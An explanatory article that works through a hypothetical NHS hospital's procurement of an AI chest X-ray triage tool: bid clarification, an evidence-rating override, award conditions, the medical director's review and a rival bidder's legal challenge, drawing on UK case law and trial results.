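A's bid contradicts itself, so the hospital asks A about it before applying the rule. In *Working on Wellbeing Ltd Trading as Optima Health v Secretary of State* (2025), the Court of Appeal considered when a buyer should do this. The Department for Work and Pensions had excluded the best bid for an occupational health contract because three of its 133 priced items exceeded a maximum. The errors changed the price used in the evaluation by £600, or 0.02%. The court held that the department should have reduced those prices to the maximum or, at least, asked the bidder about them.

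The judgment sets out three stages. First, the error or ambiguity must be obvious to the buyer and material to the outcome. The buyer must then consider whether to ask about it, which will usually be better than excluding the bid. Finally, the bidder may explain or correct its bid, but it may not submit what is effectively a new bid or "have another go". The case arose under older regulations, but the law firm Trowers & Hamlins thinks the principles are likely to apply under the Procurement Act 2023 too.

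The contradiction in A's bid is obvious and determines whether A can win, so on 10 June the hospital writes to A: "Your bid describes three hospitals as external validation sites, but Appendix C lists them as sources of development data. Please explain, and point to any results in your bid from a hospital that supplied no development data." B's bid contains no such contradiction, so the hospital doesn't send B a request.

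A replies on 15 June that the validation used different patients from the same three hospitals, and attaches a new report with good results from a fourth hospital. The analysts accept the explanation but do not mark the new report, because B had no chance to add evidence after the deadline. Leaving the report out is uncomfortable, since it might show that A's product is safe, but accepting it would let A improve its bid after the competition had closed.

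### The override entry

When the analysts meet on 16 June, they could settle on 80 because it is halfway between 75 and 85. The file would then contain a number but no reason for it. They write this instead:

> The tool rated product A's evidence 35, and we agreed on 80. The tool counted three hospitals as external, but A's supplier has confirmed that all three supplied development data. The bid therefore has no results from an independent hospital, and the published guide requires a rating of at least 75. We chose a rating above 75 because all three hospitals use the same make of scanner, which we do not have. We kept it below 85 because the supplier reports results by age and sex. The new rating changes the tier from low to high.

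A's other four ratings contribute 21 points, so its total is 21 + 0.25 × its evidence rating. A rating of 80 gives a total of 41, which is moderate and 5.25 points below B's. Even if the analysts had given A's evidence the worst possible rating of 100, its total would have been 46, and A would still have looked slightly safer than B.

The other dimensions have the same problem. Raising any one of A's original ratings to 100 would give a total between 37.75 and 47.75, which is in the moderate tier. Only the published rule puts A in the high tier.

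A buyer can find this out before inviting bids. The Welsh Government's *Procurement Act 2023 guidance assessing competitive tenders* advises buyers to test how different methods and weights would work in different scenarios. This hospital had tried a rating of 100 on each dimension in turn, and added the rule after seeing how little the totals changed.

### Recommending B with conditions

The analysts rated B's evidence at 40 and 50, so the tool's score of 45 stands. B has results from two hospitals that played no part in its development. It is the only bid left, but under section 19 of the Procurement Act it must still meet the hospital's requirements.

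The analysts recommend B on two conditions. Both are already in the draft contract the hospital published with the tender, so they do not change the terms on which the suppliers competed.

The first is a test on 2,000 of the hospital's own X-rays, during which B's results do not affect the queue. B must flag at least 85% of the X-rays in which radiologists find an urgent abnormality, and no more than 20% of the rest. If 200 of the X-rays are urgent, B must flag at least 170 of them and at most 360 of the other 1,800. If B only just passed, it would flag 530 X-rays, about a quarter of the total, and about a third of those would be urgent. If B fails, the hospital can end the contract without charge.

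The second condition addresses B's rating of 50 for data protection. Before the test begins, B's supplier must show where it stores the X-rays and prove that it deletes its copies after 30 days.

### The approver's questions

The approver is the hospital's medical director. She receives the file on 18 June and sends back three questions on 24 June.

Her hardest question is whether reading X-rays in a different order will help patients. The largest piece of evidence in the file is *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026), which reports a trial at five NHS trusts covering 93,326 chest X-rays requested by GPs and other primary care staff. AI examined every X-ray, and on days the researchers chose at random, it also moved abnormal ones up the queue.

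On those days the median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34.1. The median time to a CT scan, usually the next test, was 53 days with or without reordering. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis did not differ significantly, at 44 days with reordering and 46 without. Woznitza and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not use AI to reorder X-rays in this setting. They suggest that the trusts lacked the capacity to report X-rays immediately and arrange the next tests. In an earlier study by members of the same team, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients for a same-day CT scan, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32.

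The analysts reply that the trial did not cover patients in the emergency department or on the wards, where a collapsed lung may need treatment within hours. They admit that B's bid does not show a benefit for those patients either. The trial gives some support for using AI as a second reader. Among the 558 patients with lung cancer, 53 had an X-ray that the radiologist reported as normal and the AI marked as abnormal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days for patients whose X-rays both found abnormal. This was an exploratory analysis, so it does not prove that acting on the AI's marks would have led to earlier diagnoses.

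The medical director adds a third condition. B must not reorder X-rays requested by GPs unless the hospital can offer those patients a same-day CT scan. For emergency and ward patients, the hospital will measure the time from X-ray to treatment before and after it switches B on. If that time has not fallen after a year, the hospital will use the contract's break clause.

She also wants to know who will deal with disagreements between B and the radiologists. In the trial, the AI's findings differed from the radiology report on 30.3% of X-rays. At that rate, the 20,000 X-rays a year from the emergency department and wards would lead to about 17 disagreements a day.

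According to the trial's summary, experts found something to act on in 6,750 of its 28,261 disagreements (23.9%), but this figure appears to be too high. The detailed results list only 4,994 such cases. The difference, 1,756, equals the number of disagreements that nobody reviewed. Among the disagreements that experts reviewed, the share was 18.8%.

The analysts propose that radiologists read each X-ray before looking at B's marks, as staff did in the NHS chest-scan programme that Ramsay and colleagues studied. A senior radiologist would then spend about three minutes on each of an estimated 17 disagreements a day, or about 50 minutes in total. The head of radiology confirms that the department can spare the time. The local test will show whether the estimated number of disagreements is realistic.

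Finally, the medical director asks whether the hospital is rejecting A for a fault that most products share. Weak evidence is common. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for published studies of 173 products on the European market. By March 2023, 66% of the products had at least one peer-reviewed paper. Among the papers added since the previous review in 2020, 45% were independent of the vendor and 41% used data from more than one centre. But products for chest imaging had the most evidence about effects on clinical decisions, patients or costs, and B met the same requirement that A failed, so the hospital isn't asking for something that no supplier can provide.

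She also notices that the radiographer's rating of 75 is exactly on the threshold. The analysts point to the guide, which requires a rating of at least 75 for any product without results from an independent hospital, so a rating of 74 would have been a mistake.

She signs on 29 June, 11 days after receiving the file. She writes beside her name: "I have read both validation reports and A's reply. I accept B's remaining risk on the three conditions. I would have refused a purchase that reordered GP requests."

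### The decision record in brief

| Entry | What the record says |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Mark abnormal chest X-rays; reorder those from the emergency department and wards |
| Options compared | A; B; immediate reporting by radiographers without AI (three posts vacant); no purchase |
| Tool's result | A 29.75, low; B 46.25, moderate; version 2.1, all answers attached |
| Analysts' ratings, 8 June | A's evidence 75 and 85, locked before they saw the tool's 35 |
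| Clarification, 10–15 June | A confirms that all three validation hospitals supplied development data; new report not marked |
| Override, 16 June | A's evidence raised from 35 to 80; total 41; high under the published rule |
| Recommendation, 18 June | Buy B, subject to a local test and proof of data storage and deletion |
| Dissent | The data scientist wanted 3,000 X-rays in the test; the radiographer thought staff could read only 2,000 |
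| Approval, 29 June | Medical director; three questions and answers attached; third condition added |
| What would change the decision | Failure in the local test, or no faster treatment after a year |

### A's challenge and the hospital's answer

The hospital sends both suppliers their assessment summaries on 30 June and publishes the award notice the next day. A objects on 6 July, during the standstill period. It had more marks for quality and price than B and a lower risk total, even after the override. It argues that its validation was external because the patients were new to the product, and that the hospital ignored good results from a fourth hospital.

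The High Court's judgment in *Lancashire Care NHS Foundation Trust & Anor v Lancashire County Council* (2018) shows what can happen when a buyer cannot answer such a letter. Two NHS trusts had lost a contract worth up to £104 million to Virgin Care, scoring 74.43% to Virgin's 78.5%. Five evaluators scored the bids separately and then met to agree on scores. The meeting notes listed good and bad points for each answer but did not show how the panel turned those points into a score. Some points contradicted each other, and the note-taker had deleted others. He had also added comparisons between the bids after the panel finished scoring.

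The judge set the award aside. He accepted that a buyer unable to explain its scores "fails the most basic standard of transparency", though he did not expect a complete record of the discussion.

The hypothetical hospital can answer each of A's points from its record. The published rule bars any product with a rating of 75 or more, regardless of its total or its marks for quality and price. The test in the published guide is whether the hospitals were independent, and new patients at the same three hospitals do not meet it. The fourth hospital's results arrived after the deadline.

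The dates also help to justify the new rating, because the hospital asked A for an explanation six days before changing it. In the occupational health case, DWP relied on an internal paper about its options, but the Court of Appeal concluded that the paper was a justification for an exclusion DWP had apparently already decided on.

A could argue that 80 is too harsh. According to the High Court, judges look for clear errors, such as ignoring a relevant matter or reaching an irrational decision, rather than marking bids again. They leave the buyer some room for judgement, but none if it fails to treat bidders equally or to act transparently. Even if A persuaded the hospital to lower the rating from 80 to 75, the rule would still bar A. To escape the rule, A would have to show that its bid contained results from an independent hospital, but A wrote in its reply of 15 June that it did not.

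### If the hospital had not published the rule

Suppose the tender documents describe the ratings, the total and the marks for quality and price, but do not say that a rating of 75 bars an award. The analysts discover the same thing and write the same override entry. A's total is 41, its tier is moderate, and it wins by 82 marks to 77.

If the panel were alarmed enough to reject A anyway and give the contract to B, A would have a strong legal case. UK law requires tender documents to specify whether failing a criterion would disqualify a bid, and the Court of Appeal requires that warning to be clear. DWP's documents said that any bid "for any service line" above the maximum price would be "discounted". DWP excluded the whole bid on this basis, but the court decided that the wording meant reducing the price of that item. The hospital's documents would contain no warning at all. Explaining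 the decision carefully in the override entry would not give the hospital the right to make it.

The hospital could lawfully stop the competition, publish the rule and invite new bids, which would take several months. A could then include its results from the fourth hospital, and might win fairly. The hospital could also award the contract to A and rely on the local test in the draft contract. The worst response would be to follow the total without comment. The hospital would then record the risk as moderate and install a product that, as far as its bid shows, nobody has tested outside the hospitals that helped to develop it.

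### If the approver signs without reading

Now suppose the hospital did publish the rule and the analysts do everything as before, but the medical director receives the file at 4:50 p.m. and signs it at 4:55. A's challenge would probably still fail, because the reasons for barring A are sound and the director did not write them. The hospital may therefore never notice that its approval step did nothing.

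Nobody would ask about the trial, so B would reorder GP requests as well. Reports on abnormal X-rays might arrive sooner, but patients would wait just as long for a CT scan. Nobody would have set aside 50 minutes a day for disagreements, so radiologists would begin to dismiss B's marks without looking again. When the hospital's board asked a year later why it was paying for faster reports that had not led to faster diagnoses, the medical director would be unable to explain what she had expected the product to achieve.

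Something similar happened in Lancashire. The council's guidance required the panel to agree the evaluation comments as well as the scores. Instead, a manager asked the evaluators to confirm by email that they agreed with the process and the final scores, without sending them the notes. All who replied agreed. They first saw the notes when preparing their witness statements, and their earlier agreement could not supply the missing reasons.

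If both analysts had missed the appendix, the file would have shown a total of 29.75 and a low tier for A, and the medical director would have signed it just as readily at 4:55.
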